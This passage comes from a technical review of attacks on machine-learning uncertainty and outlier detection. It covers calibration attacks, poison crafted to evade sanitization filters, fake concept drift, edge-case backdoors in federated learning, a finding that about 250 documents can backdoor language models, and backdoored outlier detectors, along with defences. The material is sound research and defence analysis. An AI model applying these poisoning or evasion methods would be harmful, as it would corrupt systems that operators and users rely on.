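Ledda and colleagues also attacked segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. Uncertainty is normally high along the edges of objects because the predicted class changes abruptly there. Directly minimising the variance reduced uncertainty elsewhere but left much of it at the edges. A second attack pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background. This removed the objects and their edges, so it changed predictions as well as uncertainty. In the tumour example, a doctor would see an empty outline with nothing marked as doubtful. The published evidence for segmentation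 is two example images, which show that the attack can work but not how often.

### Calibration attacks

A program that compares confidence with a fixed threshold needs accurate confidence values, not just a correct ranking. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested four ways to distort these values without changing the predicted labels. The first lowers the confidence of every prediction, and the second raises it. The third, like ACE, lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in incorrect ones. The fourth gives each prediction a random target confidence. The attacker sees the model's probabilities, tries small random changes to the image, and keeps those that shift confidence as intended without changing the label.

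The results below, in percent, are for a ResNet-50 that was right on 88.1% of CIFAR-100 images and 97.2% of German traffic signs.

| Attack | Confidence, CIFAR-100 | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 | Confidence, traffic signs | Calibration error, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 5.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 |
| Lower all | 46.5 | 54.0 | 59.1 | 39.6 |
| Raise all | 99.6 | 12.4 | 99.8 | 2.9 |
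| ACE's rule | 50.2 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 41.9 |
| Random target | 51.4 | 55.8 | 59.9 | 39.9 |

Lowering confidence on traffic signs took about 200 queries per image on average. A car that required 90% confidence would then ignore many signs it had classified correctly.

Raising the model's confidence removed the low scores that would have warned of misread signs. With 2.8% of predictions wrong and an average confidence of 99.8%, the wrong predictions must have had an average confidence of at least about 93%, even if every right one was at 100%. An operator who watches only the calibration error would see it rise by just one percentage point, because the model was nearly always right and deserved high confidence.

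In theory ACE's rule can do far more damage. If a model with $K$ classes has accuracy $q$, the attacker would like to give every wrong prediction a confidence of 1 and every right one the lowest value possible for a winning class, which is $1/K$. The calibration error is then

$$
(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{q}{K} ,
$$

or about 99% for CIFAR-100. The measured 60.6% falls well short. Obadinma and colleagues put this down to the limited number of search steps. The attack's objective is probably another reason. It narrows the gap between the top two classes, so it is satisfied when both have about 50%, and it has no reason to continue towards 1%.

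For traffic signs classified with about 90% confidence, the attacker needed 12 queries on average to lower the confidence by ten percentage points and 99 to raise it by the same amount. Operators should therefore expect an attacker with a limited number of queries to find it easier to make a system abstain than to make it falsely confident.

Some detectors catch these attacks much better than others, although Obadinma and colleagues describe the attacks as difficult to detect. On CIFAR-100, one detector separated ordinary adversarial examples from clean images perfectly (an AUROC of 100%), but its AUROC fell to 70.5% when the attack only lowered confidence and to 52.3%, barely better than guessing, when it only raised confidence. A Mahalanobis detector still reached 90.2% and 78.1%. On traffic signs, all three detectors scored between 87% and 99% against attackers with full access.

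### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training makes labels harder to flip. It could also limit attacks that raise a model's uncertainty, since an image that an attack can't push to the boundary between classes can't become as uncertain as an image on the boundary. This reasoning applies much less to attacks that lower uncertainty, because they move images away from the boundary.

Galil and El-Yaniv compared normal and adversarially trained versions of EfficientNetB0 and reported that adversarial training gave no significant protection. Their figures, however, show that it helped when the changes were moderate. With full access and changes of up to 0.13 levels, ACE raised the average selective risk to 29.2% for the normal network and 14.5% for the adversarially trained one. At 1.3 levels, the adversarially trained network was slightly worse, at 57.0% against 55.3%. Its training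 method was meant mainly to improve recognition of ordinary images, so it was a weak test of adversarial training as a defence.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give a more favourable answer, based on theory and tests of 23 models built to resist adversarial examples. The theory concerns a problem with two classes. Let $z$ be the true probability of the first class for some input, and let $\beta$ be how far an attacker can shift the model's probability. Normal training with plenty of data leads the model to output $z$. Adversarial training instead minimises

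$$
-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta) ,
$$

where $\alpha$ is the model's output. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$
\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1) .
$$

If $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the model outputs 0.74. Adversarial training thus makes a model less confident than the evidence warrants, and Ledda and colleagues argue that an attacker must then raise its confidence by more to make it overconfident.

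A longer distance helps only if the attacker can't cover it, so the experiments matter more than the theorem. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when it is spread evenly. For each image, one attack maximises the entropy and another minimises it, and the difference is the range available to an attacker:

$$
H\big(f(x+\delta^{\text{up}})\big) - H\big(f(x+\delta^{\text{down}})\big) .
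$$

The study marks one model's result as unreliable because the model's architecture interferes with this kind of attack. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 models, with changes of up to 8 levels, the entropy range an attacker could reach had an average width of 0.34 to 0.92, depending on the model. The highest possible entropy with ten classes is 2.3, so these ranges covered 15% to 40% of the scale. For eight ImageNet models, with changes of up to 4 levels, they covered 20% to 33%.

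Ledda and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that existing robust models make a special defence unnecessary. The main tests compare robust models with one another and include no normally trained model, so they can't show how much of the stability comes from adversarial training. A narrow range also doesn't make confidence useful. A model that gave every class the same probability for every image would have a range of zero, but its confidence would be useless. The model with the narrowest reliable range has a milder form of this problem, since it was right on 86% of images but its confidence was about 39 percentage points too low on average.

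Obadinma and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they applied ACE's rule to defended models on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0 | 3.4 | 64.3 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0 | 3.5 | 43.1 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 84.2 | 4.8 | 50.4 |
| Three leading robust models | 62.2–69.0 | 13.7–19.0 | 20.9–24.8 |
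| Compression scaling | 88.0 | 5.1 | 21.8 |

Temperature scaling, the usual way to correct a model's confidence, did not protect against the attack. The attack had little effect on the leading robust models, but they were wrong about a third of the time and badly calibrated even before it.

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for this purpose, looks best. It moves low confidences up into a narrow high band, which improves the average because most predictions are right. But it adds no information about which predictions are wrong, and it appears to leave their order unchanged, so someone who acts on the most confident predictions would still choose the wrong ones.

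More recent work also distinguishes robust labels from robust confidence. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that perturbations aimed at entropy exposed poor calibration in an adversarially trained model that had seemed robust under standard attacks. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares six adversarial training methods under identical conditions. Its attacks change labels, so its results bear on ACE only indirectly. Models trained with three strong methods correctly classified 50% to 55% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. If their confidence had ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, a user could have accepted all the correctly classified images without accepting any errors. With the models' actual confidence, a user who wanted at most 5% errors among accepted images could accept only 18% to 26%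 of all the images.

Their own method trains the model on perturbations that distort its confidence, whether or not the predicted label changes. Compared with the best earlier method, it raised average accuracy over clean and attacked images from 70.3% to 71.8%. It also reduced the share of images that the system accepts but misclassifies, averaged over all thresholds, from 7.7% to 6.5%. The gains are modest, and the published tests don't include an attack that holds the predicted label fixed.

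### Knowing which predictions are wrong

To use ACE, an attacker needs to know whether each prediction is right, and often can't tell. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this weakness for large attacks and suggest using another accurate model as a guide. The second model may not need to be perfect. Suppose the target model makes 1,000 predictions, 200 of them wrong, and the second model correctly identifies 90% of the wrong predictions and 90% of the right ones. The attacker then raises the confidence of 180 wrong predictions and 80 right ones. If these become the target model's 260 most confident predictions, 69% of that group will be wrong.

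Some attackers need no outside help to decide whether to raise or lower a model's confidence. A fraudster already knows that the application is fraudulent. An attacker who wants to ruin a lender can raise confidence whenever the model approves an application and lower it whenever the model declines one, without checking any applicant.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, remove the need for labels in a more general way. A Bayesian model averages over many plausible settings of its parameters and returns a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible answers. The attacker chooses another distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and searches for a nearby input $x'$ that minimises

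$$
\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x')\big) .
$$

For example, the attacker could aim for 55% confidence instead of 95% in the class the model already predicts. This objective doesn't use the true label, but the basic version assumes full knowledge of the model.

### Controlling enough inputs

The ImageNet results assume that the attacker alters every image, which requires control of something all the inputs pass through, such as a camera, a sensor feed or image-processing software. If the attacker controls fewer inputs, the damage to the ranking shrinks roughly in proportion. In the example with 1,000 predictions, if a user acts on the 200 most confident, an attacker who controls a random 5% of inputs, or 50, can move about ten wrong predictions into that group. This adds at most five percentage points to its error rate. If the model gets all 50 of those inputs wrong, the increase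 is at most 25 points.

A fixed threshold removes this protection because the system accepts or rejects each input independently. An attacker who cares about one loan only has to alter that application.

Galil and El-Yaniv argue that ACE is also hard to notice, because it doesn't change the model's accuracy over all inputs. But a lender learns who repays only among the people it lends to, so it can measure only selective risk, which ACE makes much worse. In the four-prediction example, accuracy among the answered cases falls from 100% to 67%. The lender's main difficulty is delay, because borrowers may take months to default. A company that has labels for a sample of all its cases can detect the attack sooner by comparing confidence with accuracy, as with Mirage.

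### Lowering the uncertainty of outliers

Neither limit helps much with OOD inputs. If an input belongs to none of the known classes, every label is wrong, so the attacker always knows to raise the model's confidence. The attacker can do this without altering anyone else's inputs. Raising confidence removes the model's uncertainty, which was the only safeguard against using the wrong label.

Ledda and colleagues tested this in 2023 on models trained only on CIFAR-10, using a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 images and 900 CIFAR-100 images of other objects. Without an attack, the uncertainty scores worked reasonably well for rejecting the unfamiliar images first. When the attack altered only those images, by up to 8 levels, the models began to reject ordinary images before unfamiliar ones. If that reversal were complete, a system that rejected the 600 most uncertain images would reject all the CIFAR-10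 images and give wrong labels to all 900 unfamiliar ones. A method that measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of the nearest class also deteriorated quickly, although larger changes didn't break it completely.

The 2024 study repeated the test on six adversarially trained models, using 8,000 ordinary images and 800 outliers. When the outliers were CIFAR-100 images of unfamiliar objects and could change by up to 8 levels, AUROC fell from 82–84% to 64–68% for five of the models. For the sixth, it fell from 84% to 35%, so that model rated the altered outliers as more ordinary than the images it was trained on. The sixth model also had the widest range in the entropy test, which suggests the range is a useful warning sign.

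When the outliers were handwritten digits, the sixth model did best, falling only from 94% to 91%. The other five started lower, at 60% to 78%, and ended between 54% and 75%. A developer who tested only with digits would have chosen the model that failed worst on unfamiliar objects.

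## Rare and outlying training data as cover for an attack

An attacker who can contribute to the training data can change what a model learns, including what it treats as unusual. Attackers can often contribute, because spam filters learn from mail that strangers send and language models learn from web pages anyone can write.

### One extreme reading

If nine sensors read 10 and a tenth reads 1,000, the mean is 109 and the median is 10. If the tenth reads 1,000,000 instead, the mean rises to 100,009 and the median is still 10.

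Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that somebody must replace to push an estimate as far as they like. For an estimate $T$ based on $n$ readings, it is

$$
\varepsilon^* = \min\Big\{ \tfrac{m}{n} : \sup_{x'} |T(x')| = \infty \Big\} ,
$$

where $x'$ runs over all datasets that differ from the original in $m$ readings. One reading is enough to ruin a mean, so its breakdown point is $1/n$, which is practically zero for a large dataset. Ruining a median takes half of the readings.

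Training usually minimises an average loss, so one extreme example can distort a model as it can distort a mean. In a support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, each example on the wrong side of the boundary influences the model in proportion to the size of its features. An email that contains a word 1,000 times can have 100 times as much influence as one that contains it ten times.

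A high breakdown point rules out unlimited damage but not small shifts. If nine honest readings run from 6 to 14 in steps of one, their median is 10. Adding four readings of 1,000 raises it to 12, and so does adding four readings of 14. An attacker trying to shift a median therefore gains nothing from extreme values and can use readings that look honest.

### Poison that survives a filter

The extreme examples that influence a model most are also the easiest to find. Developers can use an outlier detector to remove them from the training data, a defence known as data sanitization. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes poisoned data designed to get past five such filters. One filter measures an example's distance from the centre of its class, and another measures that distance only along the line between the two classes.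 The other three flag examples that have no close neighbours, that a model trained on all the data fits badly, or that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data.

The attack evades the last three filters by placing poisoned examples close together. A filter that looks for isolated points won't flag a poisoned point whose nearest neighbours are also poisoned. Clustering the points barely weakens the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for support vector machines and a similar classifier, copies of two points (one per class) can do whatever a more varied set of the same size could, as long as the filter's limits stay fixed and have a suitable shape. The attacker can add a little noise to each copy so that a defender who removes exact duplicates won't catch them.

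The two distance filters are harder to fool, because a few examples barely move the centre of a class. Here the attacker has to stay within the permitted distance and make the best use of it. One of the three attacks first picks decoy parameters $\theta$, which describe a model that makes many errors on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. It then looks for two permitted points, $x_+$ and $x_-$, such that

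$$
g(\theta) + \epsilon_+ \nabla \ell(\theta; x_+, +1) + \epsilon_- \nabla \ell(\theta; x_-, -1) = 0 .
$$

Here $g(\theta)$ is the average pull of the clean data on the decoy model, and $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ are the amounts of poison in each class. If the pulls cancel, training settles on the decoy. The full version adds a term for regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. The method took 27 seconds to find poison that raised a spam filter's error to 17%, compared with almost five hours for an attack that searched for the poison directly.

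The table shows the error rates when the attacker could add 3% to the training data and each filter discarded 5% of each class. The attack had to work against every filter.

| Task | Training examples | Features | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
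| Spam in the Enron emails | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

For the spam filter, 3% is about 124 emails. The filters discarded more emails than that, but they failed because they picked the wrong ones.

The digit task resisted the attack because the two distance filters restrict the poisoned points too tightly for them to do much damage, as earlier work had proved for attacks of this size. It is also the only task with many more examples than features. When a model has more features than examples, the clean data hardly constrain it in many directions, and poisoned data can shift it in those directions. This explanation fits the results in the table, but four tasks are too few to confirm it.

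These attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean data, the training method and even the test set, and they attacked only linear classifiers. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any sentence, so a person who read them would probably notice. Still, the results show that testing a filter only on poison that wasn't designed to evade it gives false reassurance. Stronger regularisation isn't a reliable remedy either. It limits the influence of any single example, but Koh and colleagues found that it can also help the attacker, because the model becomes less able to fit the small poisoned group.

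### Moving a detector a little at a time

If a detector regularly retrains on new data, an attacker can poison it in many small steps. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this problem in *Antidote*, using a detector for network traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal traffic, and flags traffic that doesn't fit them.

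Huang and colleagues' group gave the name Boiling Frog to a version of their chaff attack in which the attacker increases the extra traffic slowly. Each week's traffic looks much like the previous week's, on which the detector has just retrained. An increase of 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of getting past the detector. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) returns to this detector. The group's remedy is to replace PCA with a more robust way of estimating the patterns, for much the same reason that one might replace a mean with a median.

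Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how quickly such an attack can succeed against a simpler detector. It keeps the average of its training points as a centre and flags anything further than a radius $r$ from it. The attacker's best move is to send a point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the input they eventually want accepted. The detector accepts the point, retrains, and moves its centre slightly in that direction. After $i$ such points, with $n$ points in the original training set, the centre has moved by

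$$
D = \frac{i}{n} \quad \text{(fixed memory)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad D \le \ln\Big(1 + \frac{i}{n}\Big) \quad \text{(unlimited memory)},
$$

measured in radii. Suppose the detector has 1,000 training points and the attacker's real goal lies four radii from the centre, so the centre has to move by three. This takes 3,000 points if the detector drops an old point for every new one, and more than 19,000 if it keeps everything. Unlimited memory is safer, but it makes the detector just as slow to learn about honest changes, which are the reason for retraining it.

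Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic works much better, because honest points keep pulling the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the new points, the expected shift never exceeds

$$
\frac{\nu}{1-\nu} .
$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by three radii would require controlling 75% of the traffic.

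The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points as its centre moves. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that restores a safe earlier state and pauses retraining if false alarms exceed a set rate. With that rate set at 1%, an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only about 0.06 radii. However, an attacker who wants disruption could trigger the pause and leave the detector unable to adapt.

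Real attacks may not need to shift the centre far. Kloft and Laskov trained the detector on 250 real web requests and tried to get 20 kinds of exploit accepted, with the attacker in control of all new traffic. The attacker had to overwrite between 0 and 35% of the training points, or at most 88 requests. The centre moved about half as fast as the fixed-memory formula predicts, so the hardest exploit needed a shift of less than a fifth of a radius. By the formula for an attacker with a limited share of the traffic, that shift would require a share of roughly 15%. A cap on each sender's traffic therefore protects strongly against inputs far outside the normal region but much less against those just beyond its edge.

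### Poison disguised as drift

Honest data also change over time, as when shoppers spend more before a holiday, which researchers call concept drift. Many systems monitor incoming data for drift and retrain when the new data differ enough from the old. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how an attacker can exploit this trigger. Faking drift during a stable period makes the system adapt to a change that hasn't happened. During a real change, individual poisoned examples can slow the adaptation or exaggerate it. Poisoned examples that together form a coherent false pattern can misdirect the adaptation or cancel it.

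An invented example shows how little the poison has to stand out. A payment company retrains its fraud model when the average payment reaches 58 euros, and honest payments currently average 50 euros. An attacker who makes 5% of all payments can trigger retraining by spending 210 euros each time, because

$$
0.95 \times 50 + 0.05 \times 210 = 58 .
$$

If honest payments later rise to an average of 60 euros, the same attacker can hide the change by making payments of 10 euros, which keep the overall average at 57.5 euros. The company then keeps using an outdated model and probably blocks more honest customers. Payments of 10 and 210 euros are both common, so an outlier filter is unlikely to remove them. An attacker could not realistically supply 5% of the data at a large bank, but could at a small shop or in a network with a few dozen sensors.

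The company could test each retrained model on a fixed set of trusted cases before using it. This would catch some poisoning, but a model that has correctly adapted to a real change may also do worse on old cases. Someone has to find out whether the change is real, for example by contacting a sample of customers. In the meantime, the company has to use either the old model or the suspect one.

### Edge-case backdoors

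Koh and colleagues' poison raises the overall error rate, which a developer can measure. A backdoor affects only inputs with a feature the attacker has chosen, so ordinary tests may not reveal it. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) made backdoors harder to find by choosing inputs that are natural but rare.

They attacked federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current parameters $w$ to a selection $S$ of devices, called clients. Client $i$ trains on its own $n_i$ examples and returns new parameters $w_i$, and the server averages the changes:

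$$
w^{\text{next}} = w + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,(w_i - w) ,
$$

where $n_S$ is the total number of examples in the round. Nobody but the client sees its examples, so nobody can check their labels.

An edge-case set consists of examples with $P(x) \le p$ for some small $p$ above zero. Wang and colleagues exclude inputs with zero probability because detectors find those more easily. The attack therefore uses outliers that are not strictly OOD, like the rare European road sign in the earlier example. An attacker can estimate how rare each candidate image is from a network's internal features, as some OOD detectors do.

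In the main experiment, 200 clients trained a network on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and set aside 196 for training. They rotated these to get 784 images and labelled them all "truck". CIFAR-10 contains aeroplanes but none from Southwest, so testing on its images can't reveal the backdoor.

Other versions of the attack made a network read the 7s in old Swedish church records as 1s, or rate friendly tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Across all five tasks, controlling 0.5% to 1% of clients was enough. An attacker who took part only rarely could still build up the backdoor over many rounds.

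The attack depended on the images being rare in everyone else's data. The backdoor was weaker but still fairly effective when honest clients held half of the edge-case examples with correct labels, and weaker again when they held 90%, apparently because honest training erases the false association. The attacker did best by mixing the mislabelled images with ordinary ones, because too few mislabelled images had little effect and an update trained only on them stood out.

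Wang and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem, which states that a network with adversarial examples can also be given a backdoor by a limited change to one layer's weights. The change is at most

$$
\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{\rho} ,
$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the perturbation that would fool the original network, $N$ is the number of edge-case examples, and $\rho$ measures how distinct the examples look to that layer. The theorem also suggests why rare inputs suit the attacker, because its construction needs a larger change when the edge cases resemble ordinary data. But it requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples, which is demanding for a large dataset. A second result, that checking a network for backdoors is computationally intractable, covers only the hardest possible cases and says little about typical networks.

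### Filters that also remove honest minorities

A server can't inspect the clients' data, but it can compare their updates. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. An attacker who could only change the training data got past a limit on the size of each update and past a geometric median, which generalises the median to many dimensions. On the image task, the same attacker failed against Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the others, and against Multi-Krum, which keeps several.

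An attacker who also controlled the training procedure could keep the poisoned update close to the shared model, and so got past every defence. Krum then made things worse because it accepted only one update, which was sometimes the poisoned one, and no honest updates diluted it.

Krum succeeded against the weaker attacker but also rejected updates from honest clients who held Southwest images. Wang and colleagues divided these images between the attacker and ten honest clients and recorded whose updates the server accepted. Krum never accepted an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several honest clients with such images took part in the same round.

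In another test, one of 90 clients held 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from WOW, an Icelandic airline. The Krum defence blocked the attacker but also rejected this client, and the shared model then did poorly on WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned to recognise them, but it also learned the backdoor.

Krum is an extreme case, since it discards all but one update each round. Milder filters will lose less honest data, but any filter based only on rarity has the same problem. Suppose 1% of 10,000 clients are attackers and 3% are honest people with unusual data. A filter that removes both groups excludes 300 honest people to stop 100 attackers. If the unusual data are an uncommon style of handwriting or photographs of an ethnic minority, the model will work worst for the people whose data the filter discarded.

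The attacker's planes differ from the honest clients' planes in their labels, and checking labels takes knowledge of the subject. Because correctly labelled examples weakened the backdoor, collecting more of them for rare cases seems a better first step than removing those cases. It would also improve the model for minorities even if nobody attacked. But it won't help with features the developer hasn't thought of, and an attacker can choose one of those.

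### How many documents a language model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) shows that planting a backdoor in a language model takes a roughly fixed number of documents instead of a fixed share of the training data. The difference matters because an attacker who needed 3% of the data for a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would have to supply 7.8 billion, which is unrealistic. In the paper's experiments, 250 poisoned documents compromised models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

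At 1,000 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents would make up about a millionth of the largest training set. A plausible reason so few are enough is that clean documents hardly ever contain the feature that triggers the backdoor, so adding clean text does nothing to correct it. This would match what Wang and colleagues saw when only the attacker held the rare images. Poison meant to make a model worse in general has to outweigh the clean data on the same inputs, so its share of the data matters much more.

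The breakdown point is therefore a poor guide to backdoors, since it measures the share of data that must be corrupted to ruin an estimate altogether. A developer who can tolerate bad data in 1% of a small training set can't assume that the same percentage is safe in a large one.

The experiments measured how many documents an attacker needs but did not test whether a filter would remove them. Removing the most unusual 5% of a large collection might catch all 250, especially if they contain strange text. It would also remove 13 billion tokens from the largest training set, probably including much of the text in little-used languages and specialist fields. Documents that read normally would be harder to find, as were the ones that blocked retrieval systems.

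### Backdoors in the detector

An attacker can also plant a backdoor that changes whether a system recognises an input as unusual. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) presents one such attack, BATOD, which targets classifiers whose confidence is used as the outlier score. It uses two kinds of trigger, both faint patterns added to an image. "In-triggers" make outliers look ordinary, and "out-triggers" make ordinary images look like outliers.

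The attacker needs outliers in the training data to plant the in-triggers but may have none, so BATOD makes substitutes by heavily distorting ordinary images. It adds the trigger to these and labels them as members of a known class. For the out-triggers, it adds copies of the same altered image under every possible label. The model can't fit all of these labels, so it learns to make low-confidence predictions whenever the trigger is present.

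An attacker who alters OOD inputs at the time of use has to overcome whatever the model has learned, whereas BATOD's attacker has already trained the model to respond as intended. Adding an out-trigger to an ordinary input would force the system to abstain.

On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the poisoned detector had an AUROC of 84.1% on images without triggers, so an operator who tested it on them would see nothing wrong. On images with triggers, the AUROC fell to 2.3%, which means the detector ranked nearly all outliers as more ordinary than the ordinary images. Nine earlier backdoor attacks, designed to cause wrong labels, only lowered the AUROC to between 44% and 60%, close to guessing. Seven backdoor defences raised the AUROC under BATOD to no more than 15.8%.

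The 2.3% figure applies when the attacker can add triggers to both ordinary images and outliers. An attacker who controls only their own inputs could add triggers to only one kind, and the paper's results for that case conflict. With triggers only on the outliers, the AUROC is 19.8% in one table and 2.5% in another.

The evidence that BATOD leaves classification accuracy intact is also questionable. Seven of the eight accuracy figures for clean Cityscapes images are identical to the AUROC figures the paper reports for a different dataset, CIFAR-100, which looks like a copying error. The very large drop in AUROC appears on every dataset in the paper, so the main effect is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

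BATOD also requires far more poisoned data than the other backdoors. The attacker replaces a tenth of the training set, which would be 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, whereas Wang and colleagues used 784. A company that sells or labels training data could do this, but not a stranger who contributes a few photographs.

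## Detectors built to resist manipulation

Researchers designed most of the detectors described so far for inputs that nobody had altered. A detector that is meant to withstand an attacker has to meet two conditions. For every OOD input $z$, every ordinary input $x$ and every permitted change $\delta$,

$$
s(z+\delta) \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad s(x+\delta) < \tau , \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .
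$$

The first condition stops altered out-of-distribution inputs from getting past the detector. The second stops attackers from forcing the system to abstain on ordinary inputs, because no small change can push an ordinary input over the threshold. A detector that flags everything meets the first condition, so testing that condition alone can give high scores to detectors that are easy to set off.

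The conditions can also conflict. If an OOD input lies within $2\epsilon$ of an ordinary one, the detector would have to both flag and accept an input halfway between them. For example, a handwritten lower-case "l" is OOD for a network that reads digits, but it can look exactly like a 1.

### Protection in one direction

Most work on robust detectors focuses on the first condition. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, explicitly leave out altered ordinary inputs. They write that an ordinary image with a sufficiently odd change arguably counts as OOD, and that protecting such images is known to reduce accuracy. Leaving them out is reasonable if abstaining does little harm, but not for a car that stops in traffic whenever it abstains.

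In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) tested ATOM, the detector that trains on altered outliers. It classified 92.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none after an attack that changed each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels. They explain that any slight perturbation makes ATOM mark an image as OOD. A normally trained network did almost as badly, with 2.2% correct, but it gave wrong labels instead of abstaining. Abstaining is safer, but it lets anyone who can slightly alter ATOM's inputs stop the system.

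*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents a defense meant to resist attacks on both ordinary images and outliers. It builds on an earlier method, ATD, whose training simulates altered versions of both.

### What AUROC leaves out

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, which Fort also used. For a random OOD input $z$ and a random ordinary input $x$, it is

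$$
\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(z) > s(x)\big) .
$$

Suppose three ordinary inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two OOD inputs score 0.25 and 0.9. If we pair each OOD input with each ordinary one, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. If an attacker lowers the 0.9 to 0.05, the OOD input scores higher in only two pairs, and AUROC drops to 33%. The original AUROC does not measure how easy this attack is, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on how far a small change to the input can move them.

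Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) report in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of 97.6% at telling photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. When they altered the house numbers by up to 2.5 brightness levels, the AUROC fell to 3.7%, which means the detector scored nearly every altered house number as more ordinary than a typical CIFAR-10 image.

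Even on unmodified data, a detector's AUROC depends on the network it is used with. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 networks that differed only in how they were trained. No detector was best for every network. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard network and then declined slightly. Most of the networks below that level had gone through adversarial training, which fits the trade-off Song and colleagues found.

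Researchers who study attacks therefore also report the AUROC after the best attack they could find and a guaranteed AUROC, a proven lower bound for any attack within the budget. The true worst case lies between the two. By convention, the attacker alters only the OOD inputs, so even a guaranteed AUROC usually doesn't measure resistance to forced abstention.

### Training on altered outliers

One way to build a more robust detector is to extend adversarial training to outliers. ACET, a method by Hein and colleagues, searches within the perturbation budget for the altered version of each training outlier that the network classifies with the highest confidence, then trains the network to assign low confidence to that version.

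Karunanayake and colleagues describe ATOM, which adds an extra class for unusual inputs and selects the outliers it trains on. In each round of training, it draws a random sample from a large collection of outliers and ranks them by how ordinary the current network rates them. It keeps a group near the ordinary end of the ranking, since the network learns little from outliers it already detects. It then alters half of the group to look more ordinary and trains the network to put the whole group in the extra class. On CIFAR-10, ATOM reportedly cut the miss rate under attack by 53%.

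Meinke and colleagues tested ACET and ATOM with stronger attacks and found both much less robust than the published results suggested. These networks are trained to give flat, low confidence around outliers, so an attack that follows the gradient may find no gradient and stop. Meinke and colleagues started their search from several points, including a lower-contrast version of the image, and added an attack that needs no gradients. In networks they had retrained themselves, changes of up to 2.5 levels cut ACET's AUROC for house numbers from 99.3% to 4.6% and ATOM's from 94.4% to 24.1%.

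ACET did much better in the version that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with a different collection of outliers, falling only from 96.6% to 88.0% on the same task. Meinke and colleagues also report that training with either method sometimes produced almost no robustness. An operator who uses such a method therefore has to test the finished network by attacking it, and can't rely on results from another network.

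### Certified bounds on confidence

A certified detector comes with a proof that holds for every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel can take after a permitted change and calculates the resulting range for each unit in the network, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes $2a - b$, where $a$ lies between 4 and 6 and $b$ between 2 and 4, its output is at least $2 \cdot 4 - 4 = 4$ and at most $2 \cdot 6 - 2 = 10$.

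At the last layer, this gives an upper bound $\overline{d}_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$. The confidence near an OOD image $z$ then satisfies

$$
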